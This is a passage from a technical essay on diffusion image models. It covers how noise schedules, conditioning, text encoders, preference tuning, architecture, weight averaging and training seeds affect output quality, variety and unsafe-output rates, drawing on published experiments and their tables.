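| Linear | 0.006353 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |
| Cosine | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.003 |

Lin and colleagues' repair has four parts. They rescale the schedule so that the picture's coefficient falls to exactly zero. A network that predicts the noise could then simply copy its input at the last step and learn nothing about pictures, so they train it to predict a mixture instead:

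$$v_t=a_t\,\varepsilon-\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;y$$

At the last step, the network's target is the clean picture with its sign reversed. The input contains no information about the picture, so the network can do no better than predict the average picture for the prompt, which is dark for "solid black". The researchers also start the sampler at the last step, because some common programs started at step 901 when taking ten steps. Finally, they scale down the guided prediction, because strong guidance overexposed images under the new schedule.

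They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with these changes for 50,000 steps, and fine-tuned an unmodified copy on the same data. The repaired model drew black and white backgrounds correctly and produced much darker night scenes. FID fell by only about 6 per cent, from 22.96 to 21.66, probably because few of the everyday captions used to compute the score describe a very dark or very bright picture.

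Longer training or a different seed could not have fixed the original model. Its estimates were right for the noisy pictures it trained on, but the sampler gave it a different kind of input.

*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a similar repair to SDXL, a later model, and offers a rough check on the averaging argument. Stable Diffusion's last step has a noise level of $\sigma=0.997667/0.068265\approx14.6$. NovelAI, which runs an image-generation service, raised the maximum to 20,000 but found that a level between 136 and 317 was enough to stop its model from treating the noise as if it held a trace of the image. At NovelAI's usual canvas size, a channel has about 15,800 values, assuming the standard eightfold compression of each side. Averaged over a channel, noise at those two levels has a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.5, at least as large as the channel averages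 themselves are likely to be.

### When the requested size changes the subject

Because of averaging, the right noise schedule also depends on image size. In a larger image, more noisy values cover the same part of the scene, so the same noise hides less of it, and denoising becomes easier unless the schedule is adjusted. In *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*, Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) divide the signal-to-noise ratio by four when width and height double. This correction improved FID by 0.7 when they moved a model from 256 to 512 pixels.

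Proponents of this view focus mainly on the extra information developers give the network alongside the prompt. SDXL's developers supplied the original size of each training image, so that the network could learn from small pictures without drawing low-quality ones by default. Users can then request a size, but requesting a different one also changed what the picture showed, even with the same prompt and starting noise.

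The likely reason is that size is a clue to content. If the small pictures in a dataset were mostly product photographs, for instance, the best estimate for a heavily noised small picture would lean towards products. The sampler settles the subject and layout under heavy noise, so the clue has most influence there. Berrada and colleagues multiply the size signal by

$$\gamma(t)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\big(\pi(1-t)^{\alpha}\big)\Big)$$

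where $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean picture. With $\alpha=8$, the multiplier is still below 0.0001 halfway through and reaches 0.39 at $t=0.1$, so the requested size affects little except the finishing detail.

To measure the effect, they generated sets of ten images with the same prompt and starting noise but different requested sizes. They compared the images in each set using LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images using a neural network's features and is zero for identical images.

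| Weighting of the size signal | LPIPS between requested sizes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.33 | 3.08 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.23 | 3.08 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 0.18 | 3.09 |
| $\alpha=4$ | 0.13 | 3.05 |
| $\alpha=8$ | 0.04 | 3.04 |

FID hardly changed while the unwanted change in content fell by a factor of eight. The FIDs in the table come from images whose requested sizes followed the training data. When Berrada and colleagues instead drew the sizes evenly between 512 and 1,024, FID was 5.04 with constant weighting and 3.80 with $\alpha=8$. This difference of about 25 per cent is far larger than the differences between seeds in the SiT experiments, though each figure comes from one model.

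Mirror-flipping the training images can cause a similar problem. A caption that mentions a bat in a teddy bear's right arm becomes false when the picture is flipped. In one example, a model trained without information about which images were flipped confused left and right when asked for a blue car on the left and a red one on the right. A model trained with that information placed the cars correctly. FID was 8.43 without the information and 8.40 with it.

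### Replacing the text encoder

A denoiser gets information about the prompt only from the text encoder. If the encoder turns two prompts into the same numbers, even a perfect denoiser must treat them alike.

Friedrich and colleagues tested three encoders in otherwise identical models: T5-Gemma, their default; CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions; and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken its handling of unsafe content. They kept the encoders fixed while training the image models.

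| Text encoder | Unsafe output, no flagged training images | Unsafe output, 1.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP lowered unsafe output more than removing every flagged image did, and the two measures worked well together.

Each encoder result comes from one training run, but Friedrich and colleagues trained the T5-Gemma model with five seeds. Without flagged images, the average rates for those seeds ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent. CLIP's 14.7 per cent lies within that range, so its advantage could be due to chance. SafeCLIP's 9.6 per cent is below the lowest single measurement, 11.4 per cent. The exact range is uncertain because the published table repeats values in its first row and first column, which looks like a copying error. SafeCLIP's rate was also about 5 points lower than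 ordinary CLIP's on both datasets, which is further evidence that the safety training made the difference.

The switch lowered the scores from a program that predicts how much people will like an image. Scores for both CLIP-based models fell by nearly the same amount, so the drop seems to come from using CLIP at all.

Friedrich and colleagues also calculated the average difference between T5-Gemma's outputs for unsafe and safe prompts, then removed that component while generating images. This did not reduce unsafe images, so a simple correction to the encoder's output does not reproduce the benefit of SafeCLIP. Tuning on the Alchemist pictures increased unsafe images about as much with SafeCLIP as with T5-Gemma, but the SafeCLIP model remained about 6 points safer.

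### Preference tuning and the glossy look

People cannot judge every image during preference tuning, so a reward model, a network trained on human choices, scores them instead. A common version of the method raises this score while penalising departures from the original model. Its ideal result is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of producing picture $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

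A small but consistent difference in reward can almost eliminate a style that people like nearly as much as the favoured one. Suppose a model makes half its pictures glossy and half matt, and the reward model scores glossy pictures 1 point higher. With $\beta=0.5$, glossy pictures become $e^2\approx7.4$ times as common as matt ones, or 88 per cent of the total. With $\beta=0.2$, they make up more than 99 per cent.

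In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured such narrowing in FLUX.1-dev, a widely used text-to-image model. They tuned it with each of four methods, using the same reward model, HPS-v2.1, then gave each tuned version 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, styles, layouts and tones.

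| Model | Reward score | Style coverage | Similarity of faces (lower means more varied) | Variation in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.352 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the reward most also narrowed the output most. With Flow-GRPO, the model lost three-quarters of its style coverage. Users who asked for "low key" or "black and white" pictures could get the model's usual look instead.

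Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy images. In one example, a prompt for minimalism produced an oily, heavily rendered picture that the reward model scored highly but a person did not. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for such pictures. Their method learns a similar correction automatically and applies it throughout tuning.

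The same researchers designed both the benchmark and the method that does best on it, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Preference tuning does not always narrow style, since SRPO widened it. The choice of reward also matters. Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044 when they added a score for how well the image matches the prompt. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) treats lost variety and unrecognisable content as common results of pushing a reward too far.

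Sameness may have causes other than preference tuning. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little variety when they sampled repeatedly from SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell with one prompt, and they do not attribute this to preference tuning. They got more varied images by adjusting the starting noise, without changing the weights. The models could therefore still produce some of the missing variety, but ordinary random noise rarely led to it.

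### Why different architectures can still agree

Models with different architectures drew matching pictures on CIFAR-10. This seems to contradict the idea that technical settings matter, but the contradiction mostly disappears if we separate effects that would remain under perfect training (unlimited data, computing power and network size) from those that would not.

Several of the settings described so far would still have an effect even if the denoiser were perfect. The text encoder and the size signal determine what information the denoiser has, and so which pictures it averages over. Preference tuning replaces the distribution of the training images with another. The noise-schedule flaw leaves a mismatch between training and sampling, and a perfect denoiser would make even fuller use of it.

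The optimiser, arithmetic precision and weight averaging affect how close a finite training run comes to the best denoiser, but not what that denoiser is. Architecture mostly has the same kind of effect, although it also influences how a model fills the gaps in a finite dataset.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, every model learned from the same photographs, and none had a text encoder or preference tuning. Their agreement is good evidence that architecture need not change the overall picture, but it provides little evidence about settings that change what the model is trained to do.

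Architecture can still affect quality considerably. Berrada and colleagues trained several designs on ImageNet under the same setup. At 512 pixels, a U-Net scored an FID of 4.81, and a transformer of the type used in Stable Diffusion 3 scored 3.02. At 256 pixels, their scores were closer, at 2.05 and 1.71.

The ranking of architectures also depends on the rest of the recipe, since settings that suit one can evidently hold back another. Among the published 256-pixel results that Berrada and colleagues collected, a transformer trained with parts of the picture hidden did best, at 1.79, ahead of a standard transformer at 2.27 and a U-Net at 3.60. When they trained all three themselves, the one that had done best came last, at 2.51, while the other two improved to 1.95 and 2.05.

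NVIDIA's *Rethinking How to Train Diffusion Models* describes a research team having the same difficulty in its own project. Almost every direct attempt to improve an existing network made it worse, because the other settings had been tuned for the old version.

### Keeping signals and weights the same size

That team's solution was EDM2, a redesign of a standard U-Net. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) found that the signals passing through the old network kept growing during training, with no sign of levelling off. They suspected that this growth prevented the network from ever settling.

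Karras and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by the length of its weight vector, so that large weights no longer produced large signals. This controlled the signals but made the weights grow faster. Once a layer ignores the length of its weights, changing that length does not affect the loss, so each training step moves the weights at right angles to their current direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length $d$ lengthens a weight vector from $\ell$ to $\sqrt{\ell^2+d^2}$. A step of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one, so learning slows as the weights grow, by different amounts in different layers. They prevented this by resetting the weights to a fixed length before every step.

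| Version of the network | FID on ImageNet at 512 pixels |
|---|---|
| Original design | 8.00 |
| Retuned settings and loss weighting | 7.24 |
| Simplified architecture | 6.96 |
| Layers that preserve the size of signals | 3.75 |
| Weights reset to a fixed size | 3.02 |
| Group normalisation removed | 2.71 |
| Remaining operations also preserve size | 2.56 |

Group normalisation, which they removed near the end, rescales signals according to the picture being processed. The final network has slightly fewer weights than the original, so its improvement does not come from greater size. Each FID is the best of three evaluations of a single trained network, so it does not reflect variation between training seeds. If seeds matter about as much here as they did for SiT, the drop in FID from 6.96 to 3.75 is much too large to be luck, but the 4 per cent gain from simplifying the architecture is close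 to the limit of what luck could produce.

Small errors in a denoiser matter a lot because the sampler uses it dozens of times per image. A slight mistake at one step changes the input to the next, and the faint details that determine image quality are easily lost.

### How long to average the weights

Developers must choose how much of the training run the weight average covers. If the period is too short, the average keeps the fluctuations of individual steps, and if it is too long, the average includes weights from earlier in training, when the network was less capable.

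Testing different averaging lengths used to require a new training run for each. Karras and colleagues instead save two running averages at regular intervals and combine them afterwards to approximate an average of almost any length. They estimate that some of their graphs took a month of computing on one graphics processor and would otherwise have taken a thousand years.

They express the averaging length as a percentage of training time, based on how widely the average spreads over the run. The best length was 9 per cent for an early version of their network and 13 per cent for the final one. It grew during training, shrank when they raised the learning rate and depended strongly on the guidance setting. Someone who copies an averaging length from a paper but changes the guidance may therefore get worse images from equally good training.

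In the early version, different parts of the network also needed different lengths. Changing the length for a single group of weights improved FID by as much as 10 per cent, from 7.24 to about 6.5. In the final version, one length suited the whole network.

The method also works for transformers. In *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), choosing the length after training improved FID by about 0.64 at every guidance setting tested. The best length, 15 per cent, was not among those saved during the run.

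### Ranking the settings

The widest recent comparison of such settings is *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026), published on Hugging Face by Photoroom, a photo-editing company that develops an open text-to-image model called PRX. Photoroom started from one baseline and changed one thing at a time. The baseline has 1.2 billion weights and trains for 100,000 steps on a million synthetic images at 256 pixels, without weight averaging.

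The table ranks the changes by their effect on FID. It also gives CMMD, another measure of the distance between generated and real images, which uses CLIP's features. Lower is better for both. The baseline's CMMD was 0.41.

| Change to the baseline | FID | Difference from 18.20 | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions instead of long ones | 36.84 | +102% | 0.98 |
| FLUX.2 autoencoder | 12.07 | −34% | 0.09 |
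| REPA-E autoencoder, with feature matching | 12.08 | −34% | 0.26 |
| Most patches skip the middle layers (SPRINT) | 22.56 | +24% | 0.72 |
| Weights stored at low precision by mistake | 21.87 | +20% | 0.61 |
| Feature matching with DINOv3 | 14.64 | −20% | 0.35 |
| Some patches bypass a block of layers (TREAD) | 21.61 | +19% | 0.55 |
| Muon optimiser | 15.55 | −15% | 0.36 |
| Extra loss separating different prompts | 20.03 | +10% | 0.40 |
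| Feature matching with DINOv2 | 16.6 | −9% | 0.39 |
| Real photographs instead of synthetic images | 16.6 | −9% | 0.50 |
| Predicting the clean picture | 16.80 | −8% | 0.54 |

Photoroom reports no runs repeated with different seeds. Every difference exceeds the limit of 3 to 4 per cent derived from SiT, but PRX may vary more, especially without weight averaging. If its results varied three times as much between seeds as SiT's, a difference would have to exceed about 11 per cent, and those in the last four rows would not. In three of those rows, one of FID and CMMD also improves while the other worsens, so it is unclear whether those changes helped. The larger effects seem too large to come from seed variation, and for each of them FID and CMMD either both improve or both worsen.

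Captions had the largest effect. However, the published sample images were generated from long prompts. If the test prompts were also long, part of the damage may come from the mismatch between those prompts and the short training captions.

The two autoencoders came next. An autoencoder determines the form of the compressed picture that the denoiser works with, and both of these were built to make that form easier to learn. Training ran at less than half the speed with the FLUX.2 autoencoder. Changing the autoencoder also changes the starting noise, which must have the same shape as the compressed picture, so one cannot always compare the old and new models on identical noise.

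Feature matching adds a second loss that pushes the denoiser's internal signals towards those of DINO, a network trained to analyse images. It gave cleaner layouts early in training, but in a longer run Photoroom found that textures stayed slightly muted until it switched the extra loss off after about 200,000 steps.

The low-precision result came from mistakenly storing the weights in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 1 can then rise only in steps of about 0.008, so an update of 0.0001 is rounded away. Photoroom also points to operations inside the network that are sensitive to such rounding. The mistake worsened FID by more than the Muon optimiser improved it, yet a written recipe would not reveal an error like this.

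Some effects reversed at a larger image size. TREAD, which saves computing by letting some patches bypass a block of layers, made images worse at 256 pixels. At 1,024 pixels, it improved FID from 17.42 to 14.10 and sped up training. The larger model also worked directly on pixels, so resolution may not be the only reason. The ranking in the table holds for one small model at one resolution, and a developer of a larger system could not assume the same order.

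Gains from separate settings don't necessarily add up. For example, two settings may both speed up the same early stage of learning. In *PRX Part 3* (2026), Photoroom combined its most promising settings in a single 24-hour run on 32 graphics processors, at a cost of about $1,500. Such a run tests the settings together, and measuring what each one contributed would take further runs with one setting removed at a time.

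## Do retrained models acquire different skills, or only different scores?

Retraining a model with a new seed changes its FID, but the score alone does not show how the new model differs. It might be slightly worse at everything, or it might draw better dogs and worse bicycles. If the data distribution determines the model, retrained copies should have the same strengths and weaknesses, but if chance matters, these could vary from copy to copy. Published evidence clearly shows that scores differ, with only weak hints that skills do.

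### What a proper test would measure

An experimenter would train many networks from one recipe, change only the training seed, and score every network on many subjects and skills. The score of network $i$ on subject $s$ in batch $r$ of generated images can be split into four parts:

$$Y_{isr}=b_s+a_i+c_{is}+e_{isr}$$

Here $b_s$ is how easy the subject is for all the networks, $a_i$ is how good the network is in general, and $e_{isr}$ is the luck of one batch. The remaining term, $c_{is}$, is how much better or worse the network does on that subject than its general quality would predict, so a network is specialised if $c_{is}$ is not zero.

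Separating $c_{is}$ from luck requires a second batch made from fresh starting noise, which changes the luck but not $c_{is}$. The following table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of acceptable pictures from two networks, with 1,000 pictures per subject in each batch.

| Subject | Network A, batch 1 | Network A, batch 2 | Network B, batch 1 | Network B, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
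| Dogs | 82 | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| Bicycles | 55 | 56 | 65 | 64 |
| Hands | 48 | 47 | 40 | 41 |
| Lettering | 30 | 31 | 36 | 35 |
| Average | 53.75 | 53.75 | 53.75 | 53.75 |

The networks tie on average in both batches but differ on every subject. With 1,000 pictures, the gap between two percentages has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these gaps are too large to be luck. Each of the four gaps also favors the same network in both batches. Testing hundreds of subjects would produce some large gaps by chance, but most of those would disappear in fresh samples.

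### What the training loss leaves open

Two networks can have almost the same loss and still behave differently on some subjects. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A task is underspecified when many trained models satisfy the same objective and test equally well but behave differently outside those tests.

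For a diffusion model, a short calculation shows where the objective is weakest. Suppose the prompts or class labels divide the training examples into groups, and group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of them. Let $\Delta_g$ be the amount by which a network's average error on that group exceeds the best possible. The excess over the whole training set is then

$$\Delta=\sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_g\le\frac{\Delta}{p_g}$$

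The second statement follows because no $\Delta_g$ can be negative. If two networks both have a total excess of 0.001, neither can exceed the best error by more than 0.01 on a subject that fills a tenth of the dataset. For a subject that fills a ten-thousandth, the limit is 10. A combination that never occurs in the training data has $p_g=0$, so the loss sets no limit on its error.

Retrained models are most likely to disagree on rare subjects, unusual combinations and adversarial prompts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by how many different models a researcher can train under the same constraints. It also argues that fitting the training data well cannot guarantee good results on data from another distribution.

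But the calculation shows only that networks could differ. A network uses the same weights for common and rare subjects, so what it learns about horses will affect how it draws zebras. Networks with the same architecture and training method may also fill gaps in their training data in the same way, as the pairs trained on separate sets of faces did. Only repeated training can show how much networks differ when only the training seed changes.

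### Unsafe output across five seeds

Friedrich and colleagues ran the best available test of a rare behaviour. They trained five networks on the dataset with 1.2 per cent unsafe images and five on the fully filtered one, changing only the training seed within each group. They then generated 10,000 images from every network with each of five sampling seeds.

| Training seed | Average unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe images | Average unsafe output, none flagged |
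|---|---|---|
| 42 | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| 137 | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| 314 | 21.6% | 19.1% |
| 789 | 21.9% | 18.4% |
| 1331 | 22.0% | 19.3% |

The researchers calculate that the training seed accounts for 6 per cent of the variance in unsafe output for the first dataset and 55 per cent for the second.

The training seed's 6 per cent share is not evidence of an effect, because chance variation in averages over five samples would alone give it a share of roughly 10 per cent. The sampling seed mattered more, and it often moved different networks in the same direction. Three of the five networks had rates between 22.7 and 22.9 per cent with one sampling seed, and between 20.8 and 20.9 per cent with another. One would expect this if the networks turned the same noise into similar pictures even for adversarial prompts.

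The 55 per cent figure fits the idea of underspecification. The filtered dataset contains almost no examples of unsafe scenes, so it does little to determine how each network draws them, and the results could depend on chance. When the training set includes such examples, the results agree across runs.

The evidence for this reading is thin. The first row and column of the published table contain the probable copying error already mentioned, though the error does not create the effect. Splitting the squared deviations in the more usual way attributes 45 per cent to the training seed, and leaving out the doubtful row and column raises this to 54 per cent.

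However, the effect comes mostly from the network with training seed 137. Without the doubtful values, the networks with seeds 314, 789 and 1331 average within a point of one another. The network with seed 137 has rates of 13.6, 13.5 and 14.0 per cent with three sampling seeds and 19.9 per cent with a fourth. The standard error of a rate based on 10,000 images is about 0.4 points, and none of the other three networks varied by more than 2.3 points across the same sampling seeds. The jump could be a real peculiarity of that network or another mistake in the table.

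A later experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Friedrich and colleagues retrained networks with seeds 42 and 137 on three datasets and report that the two seeds' final unsafe rates differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. On the fully filtered dataset, the rates were 15.62 and 15.60 per cent, although networks with the same seed numbers had averaged 17.2 and 14.5 per cent in the first experiment.

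The close agreement was partly luck. These rates come from 4,000 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the same two networks were 1.8 points apart at the previous checkpoint. Still, the later runs did not reproduce the unusually low rate for seed 137. They used different processors, and fewer of them, which may have changed how the program assigned random numbers, so that the same seed no longer produced the same draws.

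The two findings are compatible, because two networks can easily agree even if one network in five is unusual. Together they leave open whether filtering makes unsafe output more dependent on chance. The evidence that filtering reduces unsafe output is stronger. Treating the five networks as the independent units gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 15.2 to 20.2 per cent for the filtered dataset and 21.6 to 22.0 per cent for the other, which do not overlap.

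An overall unsafe rate is an average, so two networks at 22 per cent could fail on different prompts, with one producing more nudity and the other more violence. Friedrich and colleagues do not break down the five-seed results by category.

### Measures other than FID

Dufour and colleagues rescored their 25 SiT-B networks with five other measures. One is FID calculated with DINOv2 instead of Inception. The other four are based on comparisons between individual images. Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of some real image, and density counts how many real images each generated image lies close to. Recall and coverage both measure the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. A network that generates a few subjects well and leaves out the rest would have high precision and low recall.

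| Measure | Spread between networks ÷ spread between samples | Coefficient of variation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| FID with DINOv2 | 4.82 | 0.86% |
| FID with Inception | 3.19 | 1.26% |
| Density | 1.41 | 1.19% |
| Precision | 1.14 | 0.67% |
| Coverage | 1.12 | 0.78% |
| Recall | 0.28 | 0.39% |

Each network's figure is an average over ten batches, which still leaves some luck in it. If every batch used its own starting noise, networks of exactly equal quality would therefore have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{10}=0.32$. The ratios for precision, density and coverage are well above that, so the networks differ consistently on these measures, though by less than 2 per cent. The ratio for recall is slightly below 0.32, so recall shows no clear difference between networks.

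The networks may still differ in how varied their images are. Recall's measure of closeness is based on the spacing between generated images, which changes with every batch, and Dufour and colleagues attribute recall's noisiness to this. Coverage measures something similar but uses the fixed spacing between real images, and it does detect differences.

The spread between networks was also smaller for the largest SiT model than for the smallest on some of these measures. The median coefficient of variation fell from 0.64 to 0.30 per cent for precision and from 0.83 to 0.21 per cent for coverage, but it did not fall for FID.

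The 25 networks ranked almost identically whether FID was computed with Inception or DINOv2 (rank correlation 0.99). Inception and DINOv2 respond to somewhat different features of an image, so the rankings might have differed more if each seed had produced a network with its own mix of strengths. This suggests that some networks are a little better overall, but the evidence is indirect because both scores pool all 1,000 classes.

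Dufour and colleagues report no scores for individual classes across seeds. Each of their 25 networks generated 500,000 images, about 500 per class, in ten batches. Those images would be enough for the test described above, perhaps with a classifier to judge whether each one shows the intended subject.

### When skills and combinations appear

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tracked what small diffusion models could draw as they trained on artificial images built from a few known concepts, with some combinations withheld. The models first memorised their training images, then learned to produce new combinations, starting with those closest to the training images. The ability to produce a new combination appeared suddenly because it depends on the product of the separate skills involved.

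If a picture needs four things to be right, and a model gets each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four will be right in only 13 per cent of pictures. If each rate rises to 95 per cent, that share rises to 81 per cent.

The same multiplication could enlarge small differences between networks trained with different seeds. If one network scores 95 per cent on each of the four skills and another scores 90 per cent, they succeed on 81 and 66 per cent of the pictures that combine all four. A 5-point gap that few users would notice on simple prompts becomes a 15-point gap on combined ones. The first network would then look like a specialist in complicated scenes, when it is only slightly better at each skill.

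Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, also used artificial data. They found that the order in which a model learns concepts depends on a property of the data they call concept signal. They found sudden turns in learning, at which a model became able to manipulate a concept before ordinary prompts could bring this ability out. They could reveal it earlier by intervening in the model's internal signals.

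A model may therefore have a skill even if it does poorly on a prompt, and two runs may differ only because one has reached a turning point sooner. Testing for lasting specialisation would require comparing the networks at several stages of training. Both studies attribute the order of learning to the data, which favours the first view, but their main results do not concern differences between training seeds. They also use toy images, so the timing could be quite different in a large text-to-image model.

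### A run that learned its own noise

A clear case of one run leaving the others behind comes from Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*. They trained small U-Nets on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, but replaced the usual training noise with numbers from simple formulas. One formula calculates each number from the last:

$$x_{n+1}=\big(8\sin(\pi x_n)+0.368\big)\bmod 1$$

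"Mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The researchers then rescaled the numbers to follow a bell curve, so that each number resembled ordinary noise on its own, although the sequence still contained a pattern.

They ran this experiment three times on each dataset with different seeds. The three digit runs stayed close together, as did two of the CIFAR-10 runs. The remaining CIFAR-10 run separated from the others only after using more than 1.4 billion noise values. Its training loss fell to about 0.022, while its loss on new noise from the same formula rose to about 0.048. Deng and colleagues suggest that the network had adapted to regularities in the stretch of noise it received.

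A separate test supports the idea that networks can learn such patterns. For several formulas, shuffling the noise values, which changed only their order, removed most of the unusual drop in loss.

The seed alone can thus lead to a different solution under an otherwise identical recipe. But Deng and colleagues deliberately used weak noise generators. They did not see the model learn the noise when they used NumPy's standard generator. In a check that replaced the pictures with random values, the loss with that generator was about 0.187, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.184 for truly independent noise. The experiment therefore does little to explain the differences between ordinary training runs. They leave open whether larger models could exploit fainter patterns.

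### Comparisons that change the recipe

No published study appears to compare the individual skills of text-to-image models from several full training runs of the same recipe. Most evidence that models specialise comes from models with different recipes.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compares a base model with versions tuned by Flow-GRPO, one of the preference-tuning methods described earlier. The base model never rendered the words "Unlock Secrets" correctly in 32 attempts, whereas a version tuned for lettering succeeded 28 times. Tuning also made the pictures for each prompt more alike, even among the correct ones. The improvement in lettering is a real difference in skill, but the developers caused it by adding a stage of training.

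In one example from video models, the recipes nearly tie overall. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tunes a video generator using feedback on its output and reports scores on the VBench-2.0 benchmark. The table compares the original model with a version tuned on two sets of questions, one of them about physics.

| Skill | Original model | Tuned version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53.79 | 50.56 | −3.23 |
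| Common sense | 55.52 | 60.12 | +4.60 |
| Controllability | 26.59 | 25.72 | −0.87 |
| Human fidelity | 80.65 | 75.57 | −5.08 |
| Physics | 48.40 | 55.78 | +7.38 |
| Overall | 52.99 | 53.55 | +0.56 |

*Diffusion-DRF* also repeated its standard recipe with three seeds and got overall scores of 55.38, 55.72 and 55.22, a standard deviation of 0.26. The overall score is the average of five skills, so if the skills varied independently, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Each skill could vary more than that if gains on some offset losses on others, so the similar overall scores don't rule out that the three models specialised in different skills.

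*Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) comes close to the missing comparison. It studies masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden pieces of text or images instead of removing noise. It trained one such text-to-image model with three seeds, keeping everything else the same, but scored the images only by how well they matched their prompts overall.

Two other studies use several models, but neither retrains a full model. *EMoE* (2025) combines text-to-image models that it describes as having different strengths and weaknesses, but it takes them from public collections, so they differ in recipe and training history. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (2024) builds several versions of one ImageNet model by retraining only the layer that receives the class label, which has 512,000 weights compared with 456 million in the full model. Each version trains on a different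 subset of the data, so any disagreement between versions mixes the effects of chance and data. The versions share the rest of the network.

The word "seed" can also mislead, because it can refer to sampling rather than training. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) trained a classifier that identified, with over 99.9 per cent accuracy, which of 1,024 sampling seeds had produced a picture, and found that some seeds favour certain styles across many prompts. A user could change such a tendency by picking another seed, without retraining the model.

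Cost partly explains the lack of a direct test. *EMoE* estimates that training one of its models from scratch would take about 150,000 hours on a graphics processor and cost $600,000, so five seeds would cost $3 million. Smaller models need far less computing. Friedrich and colleagues' first 21 training runs took about 2,600 processor-hours, or roughly 120 each, so training 20 seeds of one recipe would take about as much computing as those runs did. The team has also released its trained models, generated images and safety labels to researchers, who could begin by checking whether the existing seeds produce different kinds of unsafe image.

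## Why a published model is hard to retrace

An outsider who rebuilds a published image model will usually get a somewhat different one. Chance explains part of the difference. The rest comes from missing information, such as a filter that the developers never mentioned or training pictures that have vanished from the web. Repeating the rebuild shows how much chance contributes, but it cannot make up for missing information, because every run repeats the same mistake, such as using the wrong captions.

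The published model is itself a single run with luck of its own. Suppose that scores from complete runs of a recipe have standard deviation $s$, and that an outsider has the recipe exactly right and averages $n$ runs. The gap between that average and the published score then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Dufour and colleagues measured a spread of 1.3 per cent in FID between training runs of SiT. The difference between the original and a rebuilt model therefore has a spread of 1.8 per cent if the model is rebuilt once, and 1.4 per cent if ten rebuilt runs are averaged. It never falls below 1.3 per cent, however many runs are averaged. A rebuilt model whose FID is 2 per cent off may therefore be faithful to the original. If it produces much worse faces than the original, missing information is a more likely cause than chance.

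### The checkpoints of Stable Diffusion 1

Stable Diffusion 1 is a good test case because its developers disclosed more than most. They released a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and trained most of them from an earlier one. The table combines Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* overview card with a surviving copy of Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

| Checkpoint | Started from | Steps | Image size | Training data |
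|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1, first stage | random weights | 237,000 | 256 | laion2B-en |
| v1-1, second stage | first stage | 194,000 | 512 | laion-high-resolution |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 | 512 | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 | 512 | laion-improved-aesthetics |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 | 512 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |
| v1-5 | v1-2 | 595,000 | 512 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |
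| Inpainting | v1-5 | 440,000 | 512 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ |

All the data come from LAION-5B, the public collection of captioned web images. Its English part is laion2B-en, and laion-high-resolution holds 170 million images of at least 1,024 pixels. The developers limited laion-improved-aesthetics to images with an original size of at least 512 pixels, a predicted attractiveness score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. From v1-3 onwards, they blanked 10 per cent of the captions to improve classifier-free guidance.

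v1-3, v1-4 and v1-5 all branch off from v1-2, although their numbers suggest that each was built on the one before. v1-5 was trained for 1.54 million steps in total and shares the first 946,000 with the other two. From there, v1-4 and v1-5 were trained on the same data, so they could be earlier and later checkpoints of one run, but this can't be confirmed from the model cards.

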